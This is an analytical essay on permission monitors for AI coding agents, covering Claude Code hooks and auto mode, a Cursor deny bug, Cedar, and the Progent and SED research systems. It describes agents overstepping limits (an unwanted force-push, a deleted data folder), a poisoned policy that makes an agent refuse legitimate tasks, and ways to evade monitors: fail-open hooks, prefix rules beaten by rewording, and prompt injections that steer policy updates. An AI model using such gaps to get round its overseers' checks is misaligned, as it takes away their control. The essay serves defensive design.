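The request combines two changes with opposite effects. If a hook's "ask" overrides a stored approval, a command that used to run without asking now waits for the user. This narrows what the agent may do, and even a restrict-only monitor should be able to do it. Without this override, a developer who once approved every command beginning with `git` cannot use a hook to get a prompt for one dangerous `git` command. If a hook's "allow" overrides a stored rule, the agent may do more, because calls that used to wait or fail may now run.

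There is also a good argument for the second change. ragnoroct described the existing permissions as "prefix-only", meaning they match the beginning of a command. A script can check the whole command and the directory it runs in, so it may identify a harmless deletion that a prefix rule cannot. If the script cannot approve it, the user has to approve the same harmless command repeatedly or write a broad rule that allows too much. SGI made a similar complaint about restrictive hooks in the kernel.

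The argument against making a hook's "allow" authoritative is that project hooks come with the project's files, so someone who downloads a stranger's code may also download the stranger's policy. Claude Code handles the same problem in its static rules. A project's allow rules take effect only after the user accepts a dialog saying that they trust the folder. Its deny and ask rules need no such step because, Anthropic explains, "they only restrict". An authoritative "allow" from a project hook would need at least the same protection.

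Another user in the Cursor discussion pointed out that Cursor treated an empty reply (`{}`) as "allow", while most other hook systems treat it as no decision and fall back on the user's settings. The user warned that this could let arbitrary commands run. The risk would grow if "allow" became authoritative, because a script written only to log calls would then override the user's stored rules by returning `{}`. Claude Code distinguishes between a hook that returns no decision and one that approves a call, and designers need that distinction if they want hooks to grant permissions.

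### A "deny" that did not stop the read

In another post on Cursor's forum, *Hooks returning deny do not seem to block tool execution*, a user described trying to stop the agent from reading files outside the current project. As a first test, the user wrote a hook that returned "deny" for every file read, then asked the agent for the version number in a neighbouring project's `pom.xml` file.

The log showed that Cursor ran the hook, received the "deny" and accepted it as a valid response. The agent read the file anyway. The same thing happened with a second type of hook, which Cursor runs before file reads. The user was running Cursor 2.6.18, built in March 2026.

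A member of Cursor's staff confirmed that this was a known bug. The hooks ran and returned "deny" correctly, but the agent did not apply the decision to file reads. The employee said that "deny" should block the operation, but had no date for a fix. The suggested workaround was a `.cursorignore` file, which hides listed files from the agent. The user replied that it covers only files inside the project, while the goal was to protect files outside it, and the discussion ended without a fix.

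Cursor's rule for combining decisions was sound. A "deny" was supposed to win, and Cursor's own log recorded it, but the code that should have acted on the decision failed. Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked is therefore too weak if we read it to mean only that the check runs. The operation must also depend on the check's result, as it does at the Linux kernel's hooks but evidently did not for the read in Cursor.

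Log entries cannot reveal this kind of bug, because they record the verdict but not whether it took effect. The user found it by asking the agent for a fact it could know only by reading the forbidden file. A sandbox that kept the agent's process out of the neighbouring directory would have stopped this read despite the bug.

Even a hook that works may block only one way of changing a file. Anthropic publishes a sample hook that stops Claude Code's editing tools from changing `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and notes that the agent can still change the file with shell commands. Static rules have the same weakness. A rule that denies commands beginning with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold however a command is worded.

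### A model that can overturn a denial

Static deny rules often block harmless calls, so a hook's author may want a language model to review each denial. Suppose Maya's script contains its own list of forbidden patterns, including `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. When a command matches, the script sends it to a model before refusing it and asks whether the denial is justified in this case. If the answer is no, the script returns "allow".

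This is useful when the agent tries to delete a `build` folder that the next build will recreate. The command matches the pattern, the model classifies the deletion as harmless, and the command runs without interrupting Maya.

Suppose the agent proposes to delete a folder named `results`, which holds the only copy of a month's measurements. A file the agent downloaded describes the folder as a temporary cache, and the model treats this description as true.

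1. The script's pattern matches the command, so the static decision is "deny".
2. The model wrongly answers that the deletion is safe.
3. The script returns "allow" to Claude Code.
4. Claude Code finds no deny or ask rule of its own that matches, so it skips the prompt.
5. The command deletes the measurements, and Maya learns of it afterwards.

Claude Code's precedence rules do not help here because the forbidden patterns are inside the script. Claude Code receives only the final "allow", not the denial it replaced. If Maya had put the same pattern in Claude Code's deny rules, the model's mistake would have had no effect at step 4. Whether the list is part of the outer limit therefore depends on where it is kept.

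If the model could only block, the measurements would survive the same mistake, because the script's own denial would still stand.

False alarms also have different effects with the two models. If the overturning model wrongly classifies a harmless deletion as dangerous, the static denial stands, and Maya is no worse off than with the patterns alone. If the blocking model makes the same mistake, it stops a call that would have run, so she loses some work or has to step in. Maya therefore has to worry mostly about missed dangers with the overturning model and about false alarms with the blocking model.

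Another problem is that the overturning model reviews only commands that someone considered dangerous enough to forbid, so they are more likely to be harmful than the agent's ordinary commands. Attackers can choose commands that match a pattern and prepare a convincing excuse for each. A safer version of Maya's hook would let the model change "deny" to "ask" but not to "allow". She would then see the deletion of `results` before it happened, though she would also have to approve the deletion of `build`.

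### Which failures stop the call

A hook can also fail without giving an answer. Its script may have a bug, its path may be mistyped, or the service it depends on may be slow. According to Anthropic's documentation, most such failures in Claude Code do not block the call by default. Since version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure` to `"block"` for a script or web-service hook so that its failures do block the call.

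| What the hook does | By default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with code 2 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Exits with another nonzero code and prints no valid decision | Continues | Blocks |
| Exits with another nonzero code but prints a valid decision | Applies the decision | Blocks |
| Exits with code 0 but prints malformed output | Continues | Blocks |
| Cannot start, for example because the script is missing | Continues | Blocks |
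| Reaches its time limit | Continues | Blocks |
| Returns a web error or cannot connect | Continues | Blocks |

Claude Code treats exit code 1, in the second row, as an error in the hook and lets the call proceed. This is easy to get wrong because Unix programs conventionally return 1 when they fail, so a developer might reasonably expect it to stop the call. Anthropic warns anyone writing a policy hook to use 2 instead.

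Claude Code reads a hook's decision only if the script prints nothing else. Some shells print a greeting when they start, and if one appears before a valid "deny", Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text, as if the hook had no objection. It reports no error, and `onFailure` doesn't catch the problem because plain text doesn't count as a failure.

"Continues" in the table means that the call goes on to the static rules and any prompt. A hook that fails open therefore leaves the static policy in force, including its deny rules, which may be quite safe. If no rule matches and Maya is in Manual mode, Claude Code asks her about the command, as it would without a hook.

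But some users write their static rules assuming that the hook will work. Anthropic suggests that users who want most shell commands to run without prompts can allow all shell commands and write a hook that rejects the exceptions. The hook is then the only thing blocking the forbidden commands, so if the script crashes, the allow rule lets them all through. Anyone who does this should also set `onFailure` to `"block"`.

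The default time limit for a script is 10 minutes, so a stalled hook can hold up the agent for that long and then let the call proceed. A hook written as a function in Anthropic's software kit for building agents instead blocks the call when it reaches its time limit. If a hook uses a tool on a server, Claude Code blocks the agent's call when it can't read the tool's answer, but lets the call proceed when the server isn't connected.

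The result can also depend on what other software is installed. On Windows, Claude Code normally runs hook scripts through Git Bash. Without Git Bash, a failed script hook that doesn't set `onFailure` can block the call. Installing Git Bash later restores the usual behaviour, so the same hook may start letting calls through without having been edited. Setting `onFailure` avoids this.

### Rules that fail

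A static rule can fail too, if it needs information that the request doesn't contain. Cedar, an open-source language for permission rules developed at Amazon Web Services, allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. If a rule produces an error, Cedar skips it and decides using the others.

Skipping a "permit" rule after an error can only remove a reason to allow the request, so the error fails closed, but skipping a "forbid" rule removes a reason to refuse it and may let the request through.

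Cedar's approach keeps one faulty rule from locking everyone out of a system. Cedar also returns any errors with its decision, so the calling program can refuse a request that Cedar allowed, but a program that reads only "allow" or "deny" gets no benefit from this. A separate checker can find many such faults in the rules before they take effect.

LEANGUARD, the guard with formally verified rules, does the opposite. Its formula for admitting a call requires that no rule has produced an error, so a prohibition that produces one blocks the call instead of being ignored.

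The difference shows up if Maya's team forbids the agent to push code to the `main` branch, the version of the project that everyone shares. She writes a check that reads the branch name from the command, which works for `git push origin main`. Then the agent proposes a plain `git push`, and git would take the branch from its settings. The agent is on `main`, so the command would break the rule, but it contains no branch name for the check to read.

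If the check is a Python script in Claude Code, the missing name causes an error and Python exits with code 1. Claude Code reports the failure and moves on to the static rules. If Maya has allowed all shell commands, the push goes ahead. If no rule matches, Claude Code prompts her. With `onFailure` set to `"block"`, Claude Code blocks the push instead.

In Cedar, the team could write one rule that permits commands and another that forbids pushes to `main`:

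```
permit (principal, action == Action::"run", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"run", resource)
when { context.branch == "main" };
```

The request has no `branch` value, so the second rule produces an error and Cedar skips it. The first rule still applies, so Cedar returns "allow". Maya could prevent this by having the second rule check for a missing `branch` value and forbid those pushes too.

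Under LEANGUARD's formula, the same error would be enough to refuse the push. It would also refuse a plain `git push` from a branch where pushing is harmless, because the check fails in the same way. Failing closed therefore blocks some of Maya's legitimate work each time the check runs on a command its author did not foresee. If that happens often, she may switch the check off and lose its protection.

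Maya can test how her hook fails without waiting for a crash. Anthropic suggests asking the agent to run a harmless command, such as `ls`, while the hook's script is missing. If `ls` runs, the hook fails open.

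## Progent: a model rewrites the policy and a solver checks for new permissions

Hooks in Claude Code check each call but leave the static rules as the user wrote them. Progent, a research system from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Barbara, lets a language model rewrite the rules during the run. The model writes a policy for the user's task and revises it as the agent learns more. Ordinary code applies the current policy to every call. A solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied, compares each revision with the current policy. If the revision permits nothing new, Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the revision needs approval.

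Shi, He and colleagues (2025) designed Progent for tasks whose details emerge as the agent works. In one example, a user asks a banking agent to pay Apple, and the agent learns the account number only by calling a lookup tool. The policy should then narrow to permit transfers only to that account. In another, an agent collecting colleagues' hobbies from Slack finds that one of them has shared a link to a blog. The agent can read the blog only if the policy widens to permit web browsing.

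### The rules

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, subject to conditions on the call's arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match text against a pattern. In simplified notation, this policy lets an assistant write to anyone at the company except the address that reaches all staff:

```
allow  send_email when recipient matches "*@example.com"
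forbid send_email when recipient = "all@example.com"
```

When the agent proposes a call, Progent's code checks the forbid rules for that tool, then the allow rules. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome, and if none do, the code blocks the call. A message to `ana@example.com` goes out because it satisfies only the allow rule. A message to the all-staff address satisfies both rules, but the code checks the forbid rule first and blocks the message. The code also blocks a message to an outside address, which satisfies neither rule.

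Each rule also has a fallback for calls it blocks. The fallback can end the run, refer the decision to the user or return a message to the agent. Shi and colleagues normally return a message that explains the refusal and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue with the user's task.

### How the solver compares two policies

In the paper's notation, P(c) is the result of applying policy P to call c. It is c itself if the policy allows the call, and a fallback if it doesn't. The set of calls that P allows is therefore

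A(P) = { c | P(c) = c }

A revised policy P′ is a narrowing of P if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), including when the two sets are equal. Every other revision is an expansion, the paper's term for a widening.

Progent cannot compare the two sets by listing their members, because there is no end of possible e-mail addresses. It translates the policies into logic instead. For a tool t and arguments v, policy P allows the call exactly when this formula is true:

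Φ(P, t, v) = (no forbid rule for t has its conditions met by v) and (some allow rule for t has its conditions met by v)

The revision is a narrowing if, for every tool t and all arguments v,

Φ(P′, t, v) ⇒ Φ(P, t, v)

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can decide many formulas of this kind, which combine logic with statements about numbers, text or lists. Progent uses one called Z3, which tests the implication by looking for a counterexample, meaning tool-call arguments that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. If Z3 proves that no tool has a counterexample, the revision is a narrowing.

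The table applies this test to four revisions of the e-mail policy above.

| Revision | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace both rules with one that allows only `ana@example.com` and `ben@example.com` | None | Narrowing |
| Add a rule that forbids `ben@example.com` | None | Narrowing |
| Replace both rules with one that allows only `ana@example.com` and `ana@example.org` | `ana@example.org` | Expansion |
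| Delete the rule that forbids `all@example.com` | `all@example.com` | Expansion |

The first revision narrows permissions even though it deletes a forbid rule, because the new allow rule doesn't cover the all-staff address. The last revision expands permissions without adding an allow rule. A program that only checked for added or deleted rules would misclassify both.

Solvers sometimes time out or fail to reach an answer. Progent's guarantee holds only if a policy revision that the solver fails to settle is treated as an expansion of permissions. Z3 is also a large program, so it meets Anderson's requirement of smallness less well than a few lines of code that take the stricter of two verdicts.

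### One task, five policies

The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools. It has seen no outside content at this point, and Shi and colleagues assume the user is honest.

After each call, a model first decides whether the call could make a policy update necessary. The model is given the request, the tools and the call, but not the call's result, which could contain planted instructions. Sending an e-mail, for example, requires no update because it yields no information that would justify new rules. If an update could be necessary, a model then reads the result and the current policy and writes a candidate policy, which Progent passes to the solver.

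An attacker who controls the result can influence this second step, so the candidate may contain whatever the attacker wants. Hiding the result in the first step gives the attacker fewer chances to do this but doesn't prevent it. The solver limits what Progent does with a bad candidate.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the process with an agent that uses e-mail and Slack and works under five successive policies, P₁ to P₅. P₂ adds tools to those in P₁, so the change is an expansion and needs approval. P₃ allows Slack messages only to Alice, a narrowing that Progent applies automatically. P₄ and P₅ allow the same calls as P₃. At the fourth step the agent tries to send an e-mail, and the policy blocks it. The fallback message directs the agent back to the user's task, which it completes at the fifth step.

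The approval of P₂ allowed more than the task turned out to need. Until P₃ took effect, the agent could have written to other people on Slack. An approved expansion stays in force until a later revision removes it, whereas an approval can also cover a single call.

### Monotonic confinement

Shi and colleagues call their security guarantee monotonic confinement. It states that the set of calls the agent may make cannot grow without explicit approval. Between two approvals, the successive policies satisfy

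A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

Progent applies an update automatically only if the solver has shown that the new set of allowed calls lies inside the old one. A subset of a subset is also a subset of the original, so every later set lies inside A(P⁽⁰⁾). The policy in force at the last approval, or at the start of the run if there has been no approval, therefore already allowed every call that runs.

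Like the intersection result, this holds even if an attacker controls the model, but it covers a whole sequence of policies instead of a single call.

The guarantee depends on the initial policy, which no person reviews by default. If that policy allows too much, confinement leaves the excess permissions in place.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested models that translate written access policies into Rego, the rule language of the widely used program Open Policy Agent. When a model wrote the code in a single attempt, it produced incorrect deny rules for 62.5% of the policies that called for a denial. Typically the code set a default of "not allowed" but contained no active rule against the action. That mistake does less harm in Progent, because a call needs an allow rule before it can run.

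Other mistakes would carry over to Progent, where a missing condition makes an allow rule too broad. The model left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that depended on ownership, and the status condition in 44% of those that depended on status. These percentages may differ in Progent, because its policies are short, cover one task, and are written in a different language.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which appears to discuss an earlier version of Progent, objects that model-written updates rely on prompt engineering. It proposes that a separate model evaluate each update in isolation from the agent. When an update narrows the policy, the solver already ensures that a badly prompted model adds no permissions. When an update expands the policy, the proposed model would be a monitor that approves the change, and any expansion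 it wrongly approved would enlarge the set of permissions that confinement is meant to protect.

The guarantee does not cover attacks that persuade the agent to choose one product over another when the task allows both, or that corrupt only the text the agent writes to the user. A(P) is a set of calls rather than effects, so a policy that allows a general shell tool confines the agent very little. Progent can check only the calls that pass through it. When it runs as a proxy between an existing agent and its tool servers, it misses tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those too by putting Progent's library inside the agent.

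### What the experiments measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent everyday tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work and plants an attacker's instructions in the results of its tool calls. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the model that wrote policies. Progent reduced the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's task, from 39.9% to 1.0%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent. An earlier version of the paper reported a fall from 41.2% to 2.2% in the attack success rate.

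The Progent paper excludes two AgentDojo travel attacks that steer the agent to a different legitimate hotel, on the grounds that an attacker who controls the hotel information could simply change it. It also corrects the results of one Slack attack by hand, because AgentDojo counted a blocked call as a successful attack.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing which tools to trust. Rules written by hand with that knowledge reduced the rate to 0%.

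The main results come from a setting that approves every expansion of the agent's permissions. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user and compared it with three alternatives on AgentDojo.

| Setting | Narrowings | Expansions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 39.9% |
| Disable Update | None | None | 2.5% |
| Auto-Deny | Applied | Refused | Slightly below Auto-Approve |
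| Auto-Approve | Applied | Applied | 1.0% |
| Manual Approval | Applied | A person decides | 0% |

Under Auto-Approve, Progent applies every update regardless of the solver's result. The 1.0% figure therefore measures how well GPT-4o writes policies and how well ordinary code enforces them. It does not measure monotonic confinement, because it would be the same without the solver.

The initial policy provides most of the benefit, 37.4 of the 38.9 percentage points. Allowing updates removes another 1.5 points, even though some updates widen the policy. The updates that narrow it evidently stop more attacks than the others let through.

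Auto-Deny is the setting that enforces confinement for the whole run. It had the lowest attack success rate of the three automatic settings, but it could improve on Auto-Approve by at most one percentage point. The benchmark is therefore a weak measure of how much confinement helps. Confinement should help most against an attacker who targets the model that writes the updates.

Shi and colleagues tested such attacks. One added a reminder to update the policy to permit the necessary tools, another told the updating model to allow all tools, and a third used an automated search for effective injections. The success rate rose only marginally, and an earlier version of the paper reported it as 4.0%. Every expansion was approved in these tests too, so they measured the model's resistance to the injected text. With Auto-Deny, the same attacks could not have added any calls to the policy, even if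 they fooled the model.

A low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop future ones. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks bypassed twelve defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success. The success rate without Progent also depends on the agent. Claude Sonnet 4 followed only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks without Progent, and 0.5% with it.

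The 0% for Manual Approval depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer would never permit unrestricted money transfers and would reject an expansion that added a malicious address. The reviewer also reviews the initial policy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reviewing expansions. Real users may approve the wrong request, which Shi and colleagues list among Progent's limitations.

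Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewing them may not take much work. But a task can have several updates. If each task had five, and each update had an independent 6% chance of being an expansion, about 27% of tasks would need at least one approval.

### Layered policies

Companies and developers often want some rules to hold for every task. Progent lets them write these rules in a generic policy, which stays fixed while the model revises the task policy. The code checks each call against the generic policy first and uses the task policy only if no generic rule applies.

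Shi and colleagues claim that combining a task policy P with the generic policy G never allows more than G alone, or A(G, P) ⊆ A(G). A small example contradicts this. Suppose the generic policy allows `read_file`, forbids `delete_file` and has no rule for `send_email`. The task policy allows `send_email` and forbids `read_file`.

| Call | Generic policy | Task policy | Progent | Both must allow | All forbids first |
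|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Allow | Forbid | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |
| `send_email` | No rule | Allow | Runs | Blocked | Runs |
| `delete_file` | Forbid | No rule | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

On its own, the generic policy allows only `read_file`, because Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. The combined policy also allows `send_email`. A true intersection would allow neither call. The third version of the paper, the latest as of May 2026, still contains both the claim and the algorithm that contradicts it.

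If F(G) is the set of calls that the generic policy explicitly forbids, the algorithm computes

A(G, P) = A(G) ∪ (A(P) \ F(G))

The combined set contains every call that either policy allows, except those the generic policy explicitly forbids. A task policy therefore cannot permit a call that the generic policy forbids. Monotonic confinement also still holds, because the generic policy is fixed and shrinking A(P) can only shrink the combined set.

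The AgentDojo experiment depended on the looser behaviour. Its generic policy allowed read-only tools and forbade nothing. If the combined policy had allowed only those tools, the agents could not have sent messages or made payments and would have failed many of their tasks.

An administrator who trusts the claim might write a generic rule that allows `send_email` when the recipient is at the company, expecting it to block email to anyone else. But a message to an outside address does not meet the rule's condition, so no generic rule applies and the task policy decides. If the model has allowed outside recipients in the task policy, the message goes out. To prevent that, the administrator has to write a rule that forbids outside recipients.

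A generic "allow" causes the opposite problem, because no policy consulted later can restrict it. Progent can apply several generic policies in order of priority, for example one from the company and one from the user. If the company's policy comes first and allows `read_file`, the user cannot forbid the agent from reading a private folder.

The claim would be true if both policies had to allow a call, but the generic policy would then have to list everything that any task might need. The last column of the table shows a compromise in which the code checks every layer's forbid rules before any allow rule, as Claude Code does with its deny rules. Each layer could then restrict the others, and the task policy could still permit calls that the generic policy doesn't mention.

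### When a narrowing does harm

A narrowing can remove a permission that the task still needs. Restoring that permission counts as an expansion, so the agent has to wait for approval. Under Auto-Deny, the agent can't get it back for the rest of the run. An attacker can cause this by planting text that leads the updating model to withdraw a necessary tool. The solver will accept the revision because it checks only for new permissions.

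An attacker can also steer the agent by manipulating how the model narrows the policy. Suppose the policy allows transfers to any account until the agent has found Apple's. The attacker plants an entry in the transaction history that gives their own account as Apple's, and the model limits transfers to that account. The old policy already allowed these transfers, so the solver finds no new permissions and Progent applies the revision, which leaves the attacker's account as the only one the agent can pay. The reviewer in the Manual Approval setting would not see this update, because it adds no permissions, and could have prevented the problem only by rejecting the unrestricted permission at the start.

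In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) measured the harm from a manipulated restriction in a different defence, SED. After SED detects a successful attack, a model writes a security rule from it and stores the rule for later tasks. They planted an instruction that made an agent add an outsider to a private Slack channel. SED correctly identified the attack, but the rule it learned also covered legitimate changes to channel membership.

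In ten runs without the planted episode, the agent completed all 50 legitimate membership and invitation tasks. After one planted episode, it completed 18 of 50 (36%), and at least one legitimate request was refused in every run. In a second batch of ten runs, it completed 52%. Unrelated tasks were unaffected. None of 60 further injection attempts succeeded, so a test that counted only attacks would have missed the drop in completed tasks.

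The attack works only if the agent follows the planted instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 did not follow it in these tests, so SED had nothing to learn from. SED also wrote overly broad rules even without an attacker, when its judge mistook legitimate actions for harmful ones.

Noor and Jiang reduced the damage by checking each new rule before SED stored it. A model generated eight legitimate requests of the same kind, and the rule had to be rewritten if it would block them or if it lacked a condition on who made the request. Fifteen rules needed no change, nine became acceptable after rewriting, and one remained too broad. Progent's solver has no similar test of whether a policy still allows what the task needs. But Progent's task policies last for only one task, so narrowing one too far does less lasting harm than a bad rule in SED's memory.

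### Revoking tools after an untrusted read

Dongol studies a simpler kind of narrowing, in which a monitor revokes every tool on a fixed list the first time the agent reads untrusted content, such as an e-mail from outside. Because no model decides what to revoke, an attacker can trigger the revocation by sending an e-mail but cannot influence which tools it removes. In Progent, by contrast, the content of a tool result can shape a policy update.

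Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if an injection lets the attacker learn only what the reference agent could also have revealed. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that an agent meets this standard if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. It also requires a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it does not cover agents that choose each call as they go, as Progent's do.

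Such a revocation is a problem when the task needs the tool afterwards. An assistant that must read an e-mail and then reply to it cannot reply if reading the e-mail removes its ability to send. Dongol's standard does not measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too. A monitor that denied every call would count as secure under this standard, so a designer has to measure task completion separately.

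Returning a revoked tool is also risky. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent alternates between reading a confidential report and reading an e-mail. It loses the ability to send messages after each e-mail and regains it with each new report. When the second report arrives, the first e-mail is still in the model's context, and the model follows the e-mail's instruction to send the report to the attacker. Starting a fresh session with an empty context before the agent gets the tool back prevents the leak. Progent can restore a tool mid-run once someone approves the expansion, and any injected text the agent has read may still be in its context.

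## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier in place of the permission prompt

Progent holds back any revision that permits something new until someone approves it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a person gives that approval by answering prompts. Auto mode instead sends most of those decisions to a guardian model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. The classifier is an approving monitor, and the user's static rules limit what it can approve.

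Anthropic described the design in March 2026 and announced in August that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while scripted runs still started in Manual mode.

### Prompt fatigue

Anthropic's argument for letting a model approve actions starts with its report in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they pay closer attention to plans, but they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

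How users change their static rules is better evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, with a rule such as `Bash(python:*)`. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad as a rule for the whole shell, since a script can do almost anything. Together, the two groups make up about 48% of active users if the percentages are shares of all active users, or about 24% if they are shares of those who wrote a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips almost all prompts.

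If a monitor can only block actions, people may widen their static rules to get fewer prompts. Suppose Maya gets dozens of permission prompts a day, and her company adds such a monitor. She still gets every prompt, so after a week she allows all Python commands. Python scripts that used to wait for her approval now run unless the monitor blocks them, so her new rule lets the agent do more on its own than before. In auto mode, Claude Code sets her broad rules aside, and the classifier replaces most of the prompts that led her to write them.

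*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a similar prototype that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started building before auto mode existed. The prototype was a hook that sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% automatically, and referred anything sensitive to a person through Slack.

Fatigue is a reason to show users fewer prompts, and a sandbox can do this without a model. Anthropic's sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, a figure cited in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argues that a sandbox takes more upkeep, because users must configure each new capability, and that anything needing the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

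### The order of decision

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out a fixed order for each action in auto mode. The first step that applies decides the outcome.

1. Claude Code applies the static deny, ask and allow rules, in that order.
2. If no rule matches, Claude Code runs the action if it only reads or if it edits a file in the working directory.
3. Claude Code sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
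4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal and can try another approach.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as those for the whole shell or an interpreter. It restores them when auto mode ends. The table compares the two modes for seven calls in Maya's project.

| Proposed call | Maya's static rule | Manual mode | Auto mode |
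|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Allows this command | Runs | Runs |
| `python tidy.py` | Allows all Python commands | Runs | Classifier decides |
| Edit a source file in the project | None | Asks | Runs |
| Download a file with `curl` | None | Asks | Classifier decides |
| `rm -rf ~`, which deletes her home directory | None | Asks | Classifier decides |
| `git push` | Ask | Asks | Asks |
| `terraform destroy` | Deny | Refuses | Refuses |

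Auto mode narrows what the agent may do with the Python script, which would otherwise have run without any check. It widens what the agent may do with the source file, the download and the home directory, because the agent can now act on each of them without Maya's approval. Claude Code asks a person before running `rm -rf ~` even in `bypassPermissions` mode, but in auto mode the classifier's approval is enough.

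The classifier does not affect the last two rows. Nuro's engineers use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, and leave the rest to the classifier.

The classifier does not check commands that match a narrow allow rule, so a rule that allows a command with any arguments may let through a destructive argument that its author did not foresee. The `classifyAllShell` setting sends these commands to the classifier too by suspending every shell allow rule in auto mode, which adds a short wait for each command.

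The classifier also checks writes to certain protected files and folders, even if an allow rule matches. These protected locations include `.claude`, which holds Claude Code's own settings. Anderson required that a monitor be tamper-proof, but the protection for those settings depends partly on a model's judgement. Users can stop the classifier from approving such writes by starting a session with the `--restricted` option.

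If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action, so auto mode fails closed where most hooks fail open by default.

### Two stages

The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, yes or no. Actions it doesn't flag go ahead. When it flags one, the second stage reasons step by step about the same input and makes the final decision.

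The second stage can therefore only make the first stage's verdict more lenient, like the model in Maya's hook that reviewed denials. Anthropic's March 2026 results show how large the effect is.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
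| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through 39 of the synthetic attempts that the first stage had caught, more than tripling the number missed.

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic collected its 52 examples from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. The set is also so small that nine misses out of 52 would be consistent with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%.

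In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tries a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The classifier detects the force-push but treats the request as permission for it. It may also treat one earlier approval as covering a similar action later. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

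Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who skipped all permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully reviewed every action.

### What the classifier may read

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups, and the contents of `CLAUDE.md`, a file of instructions for the agent. Claude Code leaves out the agent's prose and tool results.

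The classifier does not see the agent's prose, so the agent's justifications cannot influence its decisions. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and a classifier that read this might accept it. *Designing for Doubt* recommends separating a guard model from the agent's context for a similar reason.

Injected instructions usually arrive in tool results. Suppose a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user did not ask the agent to send passwords to an outside address.

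Anthropic also tested the classifier on other combinations of inputs. It performed worse on the overeager actions when the agent's prose and the tool results were included. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it often can't determine where a value came from. If Maya says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or guessed it. A default rule covers one such case by blocking `rm -rf "$VAR"` when the variable's value appears only in the output of an earlier command. The agent can try again with the path written out, which shows what the command will delete but not necessarily whether Maya still needs it.

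Anthropic has since added some facts that Claude Code collects itself to the classifier's input. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and tells the classifier whether there is any. A user's hook can also attach a note for the classifier to a tool's result. If the hook copied text from the result into that note, it would let injected instructions reach the classifier again, after Anthropic had blocked them.

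A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look like an injection attempt. An injection therefore succeeds only if it misleads the agent, either undetected or despite the warning, and the classifier accepts the resulting action.

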